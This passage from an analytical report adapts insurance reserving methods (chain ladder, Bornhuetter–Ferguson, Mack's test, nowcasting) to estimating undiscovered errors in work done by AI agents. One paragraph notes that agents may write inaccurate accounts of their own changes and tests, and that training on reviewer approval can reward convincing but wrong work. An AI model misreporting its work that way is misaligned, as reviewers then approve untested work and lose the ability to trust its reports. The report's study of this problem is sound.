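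Maintainers may already know about some of these unfixed bugs and have more urgent work, and some of the bugs may never affect anyone. But maintainers' limited time doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the agents reported a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing support for a kind of input that the program was supposed to accept made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to notice visible failures, or behaviour that contradicts the documentation, while agents reading the code find logic that is subtly wrong. For example, a user will complain if a file won't open, but may not notice that a total is slightly too low until someone adds it up again.

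### Is the supply unlimited?

If most real bugs outlast a decade, the total may be too large to be worth estimating. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the total for security flaws is "essentially unlimited in practice". His argument starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Spring then imagines a function that labels each state of a program as secure or insecure. Labelling them all would require knowing whether the states ever come to an end, which amounts to knowing whether the program stops. So no function can do this for every program.

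Spring also considers the objection that real computers have limited memory. The number of possible states of a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a search secure against brute force when the number of possibilities has 78 digits. Even if a verification tool could reduce every kilobyte to one checkable statement, the number of combinations would still have about a million digits. Spring concludes that there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and advises organisations to focus on fast repairs and on systems that can withstand an attack.

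Spring's argument establishes that nobody can certify a list of a program's flaws as complete, but the list could still be short or even empty. Spring also treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable", but his states are labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any collection of them is countable. The figures about memory indicate the size of the space to be searched, not the number of flaws in it. One faulty line can produce a vast number of insecure states that a single repair removes, and Spring himself counts equivalent crashes as one vulnerability. If flaws are counted by repairs, a program of finite length has a finite number of them.

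Data support his conclusion better than the theory does. GitHub ran the same analysis tool over five years of changes to several thousand projects and found that a line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. In PROBE, repeated audits by the same model kept producing findings that earlier audits had missed. "Practically unlimited" may be a fair description of the errors in a large codebase, in which case the share found so far is close to zero and F(a) is no longer useful.

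Forecasts over a fixed period are still possible when some errors are found very late or never. The number of errors that people will find in the next three years depends on how hard they look and how easy the errors are to notice, and it is a definite number however many remain. Spring leaves open whether finding the next flaw could become so expensive that attackers give up, which is also a question about the rate of discovery.

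The estimate also depends on how errors are counted. The invented firm counts at most one error per task, so cohort D can't contain more than 3,400. For software tasks, with a strict enough definition of an error, the true figure might be close to that limit, and an error rate near 100% would not help anyone choose between two models. Spring notes that whether something is a vulnerability depends on the security policy of the organisation concerned. A firm needs a similar policy for errors, such as a minimum cost or a list of consequences that count, before the number of hidden errors means much.

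### Errors that look right

Some errors surface late because nobody uses the work. Others are subtle enough that a reviewer has already missed them, and review increases their share of the remaining errors. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 800 are obvious and 200 subtle. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The accepted work then contains 80 obvious errors and 180 subtle ones, so the subtle share has risen from 20% to 69%.

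Now suppose people find 50, 20 and 10 obvious errors in the first three quarters, plus five subtle ones every quarter. The cumulative count over the first year is 55, 80, 95 and 100. Another 160 errors remain, and at five a quarter they will take eight years to surface. But growth seems to be dying out, and Mack's straight line gives a tail factor of 1.03, or three errors still to come. The second year would expose the mistake, because the count would go on to 105 and 110 when the fitted line predicted almost no growth.

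A firm may not get that warning. Errors that passed the first check are likely to pass a second one of the same kind, whether the second checker is a colleague with the same habits or an AI model with the same blind spots. Different checkers do disagree. A researcher checked 100 PROBE bugs by hand and rejected 12. An AI agent with access to each project's history had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six of those were among the researcher's 12. Each had passed items that the other thought were wrong, and a firm with only one of them would never have known about those items.

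AI agents also make the checker's job harder in a way that has no close match in insurance. An agent often writes the account of its own work, including which files it changed and which tests it ran. If that account is wrong, a reviewer who relies on it may approve untested work. Training may add to the problem, because a model rewarded for reviewers' approval is rewarded for convincing work even when the work is wrong. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

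If a new model's mistakes are harder to spot, the log will contain fewer errors, and the chain ladder will give a lower estimate of hidden ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes would produce the same log. A random audit can distinguish the two cases if the auditor redoes the tasks from the original materials before reading the agent's account.

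## When errors start being found faster or slower

Both methods take the share of errors found by each age in older cohorts and apply it to newer ones. This works only if people keep finding errors at the same pace. Reviewers may fall behind as agents produce more work, or a firm may buy a tool that searches a year of old work in an afternoon. Such changes usually affect every cohort from the same date, so actuaries call them calendar-period effects, and they run along a diagonal of the triangle.

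### Two changes in a log without noise

To isolate the effect, suppose the invented firm's log contains no random variation. Every cohort has errors in exactly 10% of its tasks. People find 40% of those errors by age 1, 70% by age 2, 90% by age 3 and all by age 4. Some counts are fractions because they are averages.

| Cohort | All errors | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
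| A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 150 | 60 | 105 | 135 | |
| C | 225 | 90 | 157.5 | | |
| D | 340 | 136 | | | |

The development factors are 1.75, 1.286 and 1.111. Both methods correctly estimate about 287 hidden errors, 204 of them in cohort D.

Now suppose that the people who check accepted work were overloaded from October to December and found only 25% of cohort D's errors instead of 40%. The log contains 85 errors from D, and 255 are still hidden. The chain ladder multiplies 85 by 2.5 to estimate about 213 errors in total, which leaves 128 hidden, half the true number. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate stays at 204 hidden errors. It is too low by 51, the number of errors that checkers would normally have found that quarter but didn't.

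Suppose instead that the checkers kept their usual pace, and that on 31 December a one-off audit found half of the errors still hidden in each cohort. Known errors in D jump from 136 to 238, and only 143 errors remain hidden in the whole year's work. The chain ladder estimate is 546. Most of the excess comes from the higher counts, which would give 455 even with the old factors. The rest arises because the audit makes B and C appear to grow faster than A did, which raises the first factor to 1.93 and the second to 1.33. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is 308 with the new factors. With the old ones it is 287, the number hidden before the audit.

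| Change | Cohorts | Truly hidden | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter–Ferguson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower checking | D | 255 | 128 | 204 |
| Slower checking | All | 338 | 210 | 287 |
| One-off audit | D | 102 | 439 | 221 |
| One-off audit | All | 143 | 546 | 308 |

The chain ladder overestimates hidden errors when discovery speeds up and underestimates them when it slows down, because it treats the number found as a fixed fraction of the total. If the total is fixed, each extra error found in D leaves one fewer hidden but raises the chain ladder's estimate of hidden errors by 1.5. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula does not use the count, so its estimate is off by less.

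Subtracting the errors found from the expected 340 gives the right answer in both cases only because the example fixes the error rate at 10%. In a real log, 85 known errors could equally mean that the agents made errors in only 6.25% of D's tasks and people found them at the usual speed.

The next quarter's estimate is then too high instead of too low. Suppose the overloaded checkers catch up by the end of March, so that people have found the usual 70% of cohort D's errors. D's count has then grown from 85 to 238, a factor of 2.8, which raises the pooled first factor from 1.75 to 2.07. If the firm accepted 5,000 tasks between January and March and found the usual 200 of their 500 errors, the chain ladder gives 393 hidden errors in that work when there are really 300.

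A result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps estimate the effect of a lasting slowdown in finding errors. When errors are made at a steady rate, the number undiscovered at any moment equals the number made per period multiplied by the average time taken to find one. In the pattern above, 60% of the newest quarter's errors are undiscovered, plus 30% of the previous quarter's and 10% of the one before, which adds up to one quarter's worth. If every error took twice as long to find, the firm's log would show fewer errors for a while, but the number undiscovered would rise to two quarters' worth.

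### Reviewers with twice the load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a software company that went through something close to the first scenario. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

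Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI review bots covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

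Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) stayed flat or fell slightly. Quality could still have fallen, because the revert share depends on both how many faulty changes the company merged and how many of them people noticed in time to revert. If 5% of changes are faulty and people soon find 40% of them, 2% of all changes end in a revert. If 8% are faulty and people soon find 25%, the figure is also 2%.

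Errors could plausibly become more common and take longer to be found at the same time. Less thorough review before a merge lets more errors into the accepted work, and the same overloaded people probably have less time to notice them afterwards. The study measured only the review before merging, so the slower discovery is a guess. The bots may also have caught the errors that humans no longer did, or quality may have been stable.

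Growth also lowers the revert share mechanically. A revert in April undoes a change from an earlier month, when the company merged less, but the calculation divides April's reverts by April's larger total. Volume grew by about 9% a month on average, so if a typical revert comes a month after the merge, the share is about 8% too low. The researchers mention this dilution. From the reverts and their count of early bug fixes, they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they say such short-term measures miss defects and incidents.

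A triangle of reverts could help settle the question, because the company has the merge date of every change. If people had only become slower at finding errors, the early 2026 cohorts would start with few reverts, and their counts would then grow by larger factors than those of the 2024 cohorts. This pattern would take months to appear, and the triangle would still miss errors that nobody finds.

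Studies differ on how common this overload is. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI-assisted authoring adds to the review burden, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Developers who had adopted AI review tools didn't report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. The human review rate for pull requests without traces of AI stayed at about 80%. The median gap between these and AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Review fell most clearly among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in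 early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when the researchers counted only repositories that were active throughout.

In open-source projects more broadly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, and that the unreviewed share of agents' pull requests has been falling. Projects that do skip reviews merge 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% for restructured code and 25% for bug fixes. The study's interpretation is that maintainers decide what to review by perceived risk. If they also check merged work by perceived risk, errors in test code will surface more slowly than errors in bug fixes, and a shift in the mix of work will change how quickly errors are found overall, even if nobody works faster or slower.

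### Thousands of vulnerabilities at once

Discovery can also speed up suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco access to an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after one month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

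Humans probably wrote most of this code, but the effect on a triangle would be the same for AI work. Almost all of these flaws were already in the software, and the search found them months or years sooner. A chain ladder run in May 2026 would have multiplied the surge by the usual factors and forecast far more flaws still to come. The number left could still be large, though, because no one knows what share the search caught.

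Anthropic also searched open-source software, and there the figures show that "discovery" can refer to several events. On the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, the counts were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models flagged | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
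| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A log that counts candidates would contain 60 times as many errors as one that counts patches. Confirmation is the stage closest to this report's definition of discovery, though 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. The 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for the candidates still waiting, because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe ones.

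Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the pace. The outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings in at most a year. Even if the 3,225 direct reports needed no review, the remaining candidates would take over four more years at that rate. With a queue like this, the number of errors confirmed each month depends on how many people are checking. A cohort with twice as many errors would produce the same monthly count, so the chain ladder's assumption that growth is proportional to the errors already known no longer holds.

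Maintainers also have a backlog. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier saw "something fishy" in a long list of flaws with so few patches, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's explanations were that most reports were still within the usual 90-day window, that some patches are unannounced, and that maintainers were overloaded. By November maintainers had patched about 12% of all the reported flaws, so the 90-day window was probably not the main reason so few had been patched. A researcher who dated errors by their repair, as PROBE does, would see only a small rise in 2026, then a long run of late repairs that looked like slow discovery.

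### Mack's test for an unusual quarter

Mack designed a test for calendar-period effects that uses only the triangle:

1. Calculate every cohort's growth ratio from each age to the next.
2. Within each column, mark the ratios above the median as large and those below it as small. Drop any that equals the median.
3. For each diagonal, count the large and the small ratios. If nothing unusual happened in that period, each ratio is equally likely to be either.
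4. Take the smaller of the two counts and calculate the chance that it would be this small or smaller. If the chance is below 10%, treat the period as unusual.
5. Give the ratios of the dominant type in that period half their normal weight when calculating the development factors.

The chance that five usable ratios on a diagonal are all large or all small is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, which is low enough for the period to count as unusual. With four ratios the chance is 12.5%, which is too high. The invented firm's latest diagonal has three ratios, but step 2 removes one because it is alone in its column, and the other two will agree by chance half the time. A triangle needs at least seven cohorts for the test to identify any period as unusual. Twelve monthly cohorts would give up to ten usable ratios on the latest diagonal, and the period would count as unusual if at most one differed from the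 rest.

A high diagonal also affects the next period's ratios. After the December audit, D's count would grow from 238 to only 289 by the end of March, a factor of 1.21 instead of 1.75, because the audit had already found half of the errors that people would have come across. Large ratios in one quarter followed by small ones in the next therefore suggest a one-off search.

Step 5 does little to correct the newest estimate, however, because every projection still starts from the inflated diagonal, whatever the weights. If the firm knows about the audit and halves the weight of the affected ratios, the chain ladder's total falls from 546 to 516, although only 143 errors are hidden. Dropping those ratios brings it down to 455.

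The test will also miss a steady trend. Mack points out that the chain ladder extends a constant rate of inflation into the future, because that inflation becomes part of the development factors. If a team logged 5% more finds each quarter, whatever the age of the work, the ratios in each column would stay the same, and no diagonal would stand out. The test can be run without knowing what changed, but it can't show the cause or whether the change will last. For example, an audit could produce the same diagonal as a month in which the agents' users were unusually careless.

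### Restating old counts at today's speed

The actuaries James Berquist and Richard Sherman published a more direct correction in 1977. If an insurer knows that its claims department has become faster or slower at settling claims, it can recalculate the older diagonals as if those claims had been settled at today's speed. The development factors are then all based on the same settlement speed.

An insurer can measure the speed as the share of claims closed by each age, because it has a reasonable estimate of the total number of claims. A firm that delegates work to AI agents would need another measure, such as the share of accepted tasks that somebody has rechecked. In the slower scenario, suppose that people find errors only by rechecking tasks, and that the records show they had rechecked 25% of D's tasks by the end of December, compared with 40% for earlier cohorts at the same age. The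 calculation is:

1. Cohort A had 40 known errors after people had rechecked 400 of its 1,000 tasks. At today's speed they would have rechecked 250 and found about 25.
2. In the same way, B's 60 becomes 37.5 and C's 90 becomes 56.25.
3. The later ages stay as they are, because the older cohorts' checks were on schedule.
4. The first factor is now (70 + 105 + 157.5) ÷ (25 + 37.5 + 56.25), or 2.8 instead of 1.75.
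5. Cohort D's total is 85 × 2.8 × 1.286 × 1.111, or 340, which leaves the correct 255 hidden.

This requires a good record of checking. Step 1 also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the tasks. If people recheck the riskiest work first, the first 250 tasks would contain more than 25 of A's errors, and the true factor would be lower.

The choice of measure for detection speed matters even more. At the company with the overloaded reviewers, the share of pull requests with any human review fell by about a quarter, but the share with a written comment fell by almost half. Suppose the invented firm's checks had declined in the same proportions. If it measured speed by the share of work reviewed, it would assume that people had found 31% of D's errors and calculate 193 hidden ones. If it used written comments, it would assume 22% and calculate about 310. The share reviewed also counts work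 that people approved without reading, where they would not have found any errors.

Restating the triangle after the audit is harder. If the firm knew that the audit had found half of the hidden errors, it could add half of the errors still hidden at that point to each old cell. Cohort A's row would become 70, 85, 95 and 100, and the chain ladder would give exactly 143 hidden errors. But to know that share, the firm would need to know how many errors there were.

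The firm can get round this by using the column that records who found each error. It removes the audit's 143 finds from the log, runs the chain ladder on the rest to get an estimate of 287 undiscovered errors, and subtracts the 143, leaving 144. This works only if all 143 would eventually have been found in ordinary use. If a third of them never would have been, the firm should subtract only about 96, which leaves 191. The method also works only once. By March, ordinary finds will be lower than usual because the audit removed errors that people would have found, so taking the audit's finds out of the log will no longer remove its effect.

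### Making the length of a day variable

A statistical model can estimate the effect of a slow period from the data. Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2019), in *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, did this for 506,235 claims from a Dutch liability insurer. Accidents continued at weekends and on holidays, but people reported hardly any claims on Sundays or national holidays. The researchers therefore gave each calendar day its own length, called its "observation exposure", which made Sundays very short. When they measured delays in these adjusted days, a simple exponential curve described the delays. PROBE's researchers measured time in repairs for a similar reason.

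With an exponential curve, people find a share 1 − e^(−α) of the still hidden errors during a period of length α. In the noise-free log, they find 40% of a cohort's errors in its first quarter, so that quarter's length is 0.51. If they find only 25%, its length is 0.29, or 56% of normal. An audit that finds half of the hidden errors adds 0.69 to the quarter's length for every cohort.

Suppose now that the overload in the final quarter slowed discovery in all cohorts by the same proportion, and not just in D. The firm can then work out the length of the quarter from cohort C:

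1. At the end of September, C had 90 known errors and an estimated total of 225, so 135 were hidden.
2. In a normal second quarter, people would find half of them, which corresponds to a length of 0.69. This time they found about 44, or 32%, which corresponds to 0.39.
3. The quarter therefore had about 56% of its usual length.
4. Cohort D's first quarter had a length of 0.29 instead of 0.51, so people have found about 25% of its errors.
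5. The total for D is 85 ÷ 0.25, or 340.

With real data, the count of 44 could easily have been five higher or lower by chance, which alone would put the estimate of D's hidden errors anywhere from about 215 to 305. But the calculation requires only the triangle and the assumption that the slowdown was the same for every cohort.

Crevecoeur and colleagues did this at the level of single days, with 125 parameters for weekdays, holidays, months and time since the accident. They estimated these from 274,187 claims up to early September 2004, then predicted how many accidents that had happened by 31 August were still unreported. They predicted 2,013, and the true number was 2,049. The difference of 36 is small enough to be due to chance.

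They compared this with two versions of the chain ladder. With 28-day periods, the chain ladder estimated far too few unreported claims around New Year, when accidents are common and offices are shut. With one-year periods, it allowed for the holidays, because they come at the same point in every period, but its estimates were too high on Fridays and too low on Sundays. The invented firm closes its log on 31 December, so if it groups its work by month, it should expect a similar shortfall and would do better to run the calculation in mid-January or to compare Decembers with Decembers.

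The Dutch data also show a pattern that an error log might share. Most accidents were reported soon after they happened, most often the next day, but the number of reports rose again at exactly 14 days. Accidents dated to the first or fifteenth of the month also had longer delays. Crevecoeur and colleagues suspect that people who had forgotten the date gave a round date instead.

Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay via an EM algorithm*, set out a more general version. The expected number of errors that people accept in period t and find after a delay of d is

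λ(t) × p(t, d)

where λ(t) is the expected number of errors in the period's work and p(t, d) is the share of them found after exactly d periods. The chain ladder is the special case in which p depends only on d. Here both parts can depend on other data. For a firm that uses AI agents, λ might depend on the number and type of tasks, and p on the number of reviewers at work or on whether a new scanner was running.

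λ and p both affect every observed count, so they have to be estimated together. Verbelen and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which treats hidden errors as missing data. The algorithm starts with guesses for λ and p, fills in the expected number of hidden errors, and then re-estimates each as if the data were complete. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

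Such a model can use a workload record only if the workload has varied before. If the firm's reviewers have always handled about 100 tasks a week, the data contain no information on what happens at 200. A change that affects only one cohort is an even harder problem. In the original slower scenario, people neglected only the new work, while B and C grew at their normal rates. The log then contains no sign of a slowdown, and a lower λ for cohort D fits the single count of 85 exactly as well as a smaller p.

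Insurers can face gradual changes too. *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (Hamel, Abdallah and Léveillé, 2025) models individual medical malpractice claims from Florida and allows reporting and payment delays to drift over time. The model needs the dates of individual claims, which a triangle leaves out. A firm with an acceptance date and a discovery date for every error has equivalent data.

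### Counting infections before the reports arrive

Public health agencies have the same problem. Doctors report cases days or weeks after people fall ill, so the latest count makes an outbreak look as if it is fading. Epidemiologists call the correction "nowcasting" because it estimates the current number of cases.

*A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain ladder and describes how reporting can speed up or slow down. During an outbreak, reports may arrive sooner because doctors and patients are more alert, or later because hospitals are very full. Doctors in Rio de Janeiro are supposed to report dengue fever cases within a week, yet fewer than half of the reports arrive by then, fewer than three-quarters within four weeks and at most 90% within nine.

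In their model, the logarithm of the expected number of cases from week t that are reported after a delay of d weeks is

μ + α(t) + β(d) + the effect of other data

Here μ is a baseline, α(t) describes how many people fell ill that week and β(d) describes the reporting delay. Without the last term, and with α and β free to take any value, the model has the same structure as the chain ladder. Bastos and colleagues made three changes that could be useful for error logs.

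These models assume that α changes gradually, so each week's value starts from the previous week's. The newest week's estimate therefore draws on neighbouring weeks as well as its own count, whereas a chain ladder would rely on that count alone. The models also allow counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution would, which matters when errors come in groups with a shared cause.

The third change is to let delays differ by region. A model of severe respiratory illness in the Brazilian state of Paraná gives each health district its own reporting pattern but also draws on the other districts, so a district with few cases still gets a usable estimate. A firm could do the same with its teams or types of task. A team with six known errors has too few for its own triangle, so the model would estimate its discovery pattern mostly from the rest of the firm.

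The basic model keeps β the same from week to week, so it can only account for a change in reporting speed through other data, such as a record of how full the hospitals were. A firm would need a similar record of its reviewers' workload. Letting α change only gradually steadies the newest estimate by assuming that this week resembles the last, which is a poor assumption for a firm that moved all its work to a new AI model on Monday.

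## When the errors themselves change: new models, new tasks and shared causes

Discovery can slow down even when people check work as they always have, if the mix of errors shifts toward kinds that take longer to find. The first person who clicks on a broken link in a report will notice it, while a forecast built on the wrong growth rate may go unnoticed for a year. If agents start producing fewer broken links and more wrong forecasts, the discovery pattern from older cohorts no longer fits the new work.

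### A change in the mix

Suppose every cohort contains 100 errors, some quick to find and some slow. People find 80% of the quick errors and 20% of the slow ones in the first quarter, and the rest in the second. In the older cohorts, 80 errors are quick and 20 are slow. Then the firm gives its agents harder work, and the newest cohort has 40 quick errors and 60 slow ones.

| Cohort | Quick errors | Slow errors | Found in the first quarter | Still hidden |
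|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 | 20 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 32 |
| Newest | 40 | 60 | 32 + 12 = 44 | 56 |

The older cohorts grew from 68 known errors to 100, so the development factor is 1.47. Multiplying the 44 known errors by 1.47, as the chain ladder does, gives an estimated total of 65, of which 21 are hidden. The true number of hidden errors is 56. The firm would conclude that its error rate had fallen by a third, although the rate hasn't changed and the number of hidden errors has risen by three-quarters. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, with an expected total of 100, gives 32 hidden errors, which is still 24 too low because the method uses the old discovery pattern.

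Bornhuetter and Ferguson warned about this in 1972, using the example of an insurer that combines personal and commercial car insurance in one triangle, although commercial claims take longer to develop. This does no harm while the proportions of the two stay the same. But if personal business grows by 5% a year and commercial business by 25%, they wrote, anyone who models this "will be surprised with the results".

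Suppose the insurer starts with 90 personal claims and 10 commercial claims a year, and the two kinds follow the quick and slow reporting patterns above. Ten years later, commercial claims make up 39% of the total. A chain ladder based on the previous three years estimates 86 unreported claims when there are really 104. The estimate will stay too low as long as the commercial share keeps growing, and no single year will look unusual.

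Gross (2024), in *The Development and Use of Claim Life Cycle Model*, worked through a similar case with a hypothetical insurer. One class of its business has claims that cost 60% of premiums, and a small second class has claims that cost 90% and develop more slowly. In 2013 the insurer begins to expand the second class. By the end of 2015, only three growth factors in the triangle reflect the new mix, and none is far out of line. The estimated ratio of claims to premiums improves while the true ratio gets worse, so the managers may decide to expand the second class further.

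Analyzing the classes separately doesn't help if the actuary applies the same development pattern to both. The costlier class then seems to have improved greatly just as the company began to concentrate on it. A firm could make the same mistake with AI agents if it gives them harder work, sees fewer errors in the log, and takes this as evidence that they can handle even harder work.

### Splitting the log

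The obvious remedy is to build a separate triangle for each kind of error. In the example, the 32 quick errors found are 80% of an estimated 40, and the 12 slow errors found are 20% of an estimated 60. Subtracting the 44 errors found from the estimated total of 100 gives the correct 56 hidden errors.

But the estimate for the slow errors multiplies a count of 12 by five. The factor of five is uncertain too, because three older cohorts would supply only 12 slow errors from their first quarters. With the Poisson version of Mack's formula, the standard errors are:

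| Method | Estimated hidden errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One triangle | 21 | 6 |
| Separate triangles | 56 | 22 |

The wrong estimate looks almost four times as precise as the right one because the formula can't account for a change in mix that the data don't record.

When the shift is smaller, splitting the triangle can make the estimate less accurate. If the newest cohort had 70 quick errors and 30 slow ones, 38 would be hidden. A single triangle would give an estimate of 29 on average and typically miss by about 12, counting both bias and chance. Separate triangles would be right on average but typically miss by about 14.

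Splitting the data in several ways at once soon leaves too little in each part to be useful. If the invented firm separated two kinds of error, three teams and two models, it would have 12 triangles with about four errors per cell.

Gross argues that nobody can build a separate triangle for every characteristic that might matter, so a shift in the mix of claims can stay hidden for years. He recommends fitting models to individual claims instead, using the characteristics of the claim and the policy as predictors and shrinking the effects that have little data behind them. A firm could do the same with AI errors if its log records the type of task, the AI model and who found each error, but a few hundred errors would be enough to estimate only the strongest effects.

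It also matters whether the firm splits by type of task or by kind of error. The firm can record the type of task at acceptance, so each type has its own exposure and the firm can use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method on it. The firm can't label an error until someone finds it, so a kind of error that nobody has found yet has no triangle, and the chain ladder's estimate for it is zero.

### Replacing the model

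A new AI model can suddenly change the mix of errors, and firms often replace their models before a triangle fills up. Suppose a firm changes models every three months and errors take up to 12 months to surface. By the time the first month of work from one model is a year old, the firm will be using a model four versions later. The old model's cohorts keep filling in after it is retired, so the firm can see the model's full discovery pattern only after it has stopped using the model.

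If a firm keeps each model for r months and errors take T months to surface, its newest complete pattern comes from a model about T ÷ r generations old. For slow errors, that pattern is too old to be useful. The vulnerabilities in GitHub's data typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or about 17 generations if a firm changes models every three months. Firms may change models even faster than that. Mozilla releases a version of Firefox about every four weeks, and within two versions it went from one Claude model to a model far better at finding bugs.

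The firm therefore has to borrow something from older models. Three quantities go into the estimate, and they are not equally safe to borrow:

- **The delay for each kind of error** depends mostly on how people use and check the work, so it probably carries over best.
- **The mix of errors** changes when the new model is better at avoiding some kinds of mistake than others.
- **The error rate** is the least safe, because a firm usually replaces a model in the hope of lowering it.

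Suppose the new model makes half as many quick errors as the old one and just as many slow ones. A cohort that used to contain 80 quick errors and 20 slow ones now contains 40 and 20. In the first quarter people find 36 errors instead of 68, a fall of 47%. The total number of errors has fallen by 40%, but the number still hidden after that quarter has fallen by only 25%, from 32 to 24.

| What the firm borrows from the old model | Estimated hidden errors (true number: 24) |
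|---|---|
| The overall discovery pattern (chain ladder) | 17 |
| The overall pattern and the error rate (Bornhuetter–Ferguson) | 32 |
| The delay for each kind of error | 24 |

There is some evidence that models differ in this way. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies published between 2020 and June 2026, reports that different models tend to produce different types and patterns of bugs. It also summarises a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used AI to write code. They considered syntax errors and other low-level bugs the simplest, but found it hard to diagnose misunderstandings of the request, unchecked assumptions and forgotten edge cases. If newer models mainly stop making syntax errors, the remaining mistakes will take longer to find.

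That is still an inference, because the 34 respondents judged how hard a bug is to diagnose, and a user may notice a crash at once even if the cause takes a week to find. To measure the delay itself, a researcher would need the acceptance and discovery dates of errors that several models made on similar tasks, with each model's errors given the same amount of time to be found.

Comparisons between AI and human work have the same gap. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the 30-day fix rate was 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones, but faster discovery alone could explain the difference. If maintainers find half of the agents' bugs within 30 days but only 31% of the human ones, both kinds of work contain the same number of bugs. A firm that applied the discovery pattern of its human staff's errors to its agents' work would then overestimate how many errors remain there.

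A firm can avoid some of this borrowing by running both models for a while and assigning tasks to them at random. The two sets of work then have the same reviewers, age and mix of tasks. If people find each kind of error equally quickly in both, the ratio of the counts shows how the error rates compare, without development factors. But the counts are small. If people find 40 errors in 1,000 of the old model's tasks and 25 in 1,000 of the new one's, the difference of 15 is less than twice its standard error of about 8, so it could be due to chance.

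The log should also record the exact version of each model. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and the firm would then put two different models' errors in one row without knowing it.

### One flaw, many errors

So far, we have assumed that each error has its own cause, but AI agents often share instructions, templates and an underlying model. A flaw in any of these can cause the same mistake in hundreds of outputs.

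The invented firm has 520 known errors and a chain-ladder estimate of 271 hidden ones. In mid-December an accountant notices that an instruction file, in use since April, contains the wrong tax rate. A search finds 90 affected invoices, 20 in cohort B, 30 in C and 40 in D. The firm has now found every error from this cause, and the number of other hidden errors has not changed. But the new counts raise the first factor from 1.75 to 1.91 and the second from 1.27 to 1.39, so the estimate of hidden errors rises to 447. If 271 was the correct number of hidden errors from other causes, the estimate was 90 too low the day before the search and 176 too high the day after.

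This also breaks Mack's assumption that cohorts are independent, because the flaw put errors into B, C and D and one discovery revealed them all. The Poisson calculation gives standard errors of about 6, 14 and 31 for the three cohorts. The standard error of the total is about 35 if the three estimates miss independently, because the misses partly cancel, and about 51 if they all miss in the same direction.

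The effect within a cohort is larger. When errors come in groups that people find together, the variance is roughly the Poisson variance multiplied by

(sum of the squared group sizes) ÷ (sum of the group sizes)

Cohort D now has 130 single errors and one group of 40, so the multiplier is (130 + 1,600) ÷ 170, or about 10. The standard error rises by the square root of the multiplier, from 31 to nearly 100. Squaring the group sizes gives the group of 40 almost all the weight, so grouping matters much more than the average group size of 1.3 would suggest.

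Even 100 is a guess, because the firm has seen only one such flaw in a year, too few to estimate well how often they occur. A firm whose log has never contained a large group of related errors will calculate a small standard error, but it may still have a large group undiscovered.

### Counting causes or counting instances

The firm could count the tax mistake as one error instead of 90, which would leave the triangle almost unchanged. Some liability insurance policies similarly have a "batch clause" that treats all claims from one defect as a single event. Actuaries also commonly take the claims from a hurricane out of the ordinary triangle and estimate them separately, so that one storm doesn't inflate the growth they expect in every later year's claims.

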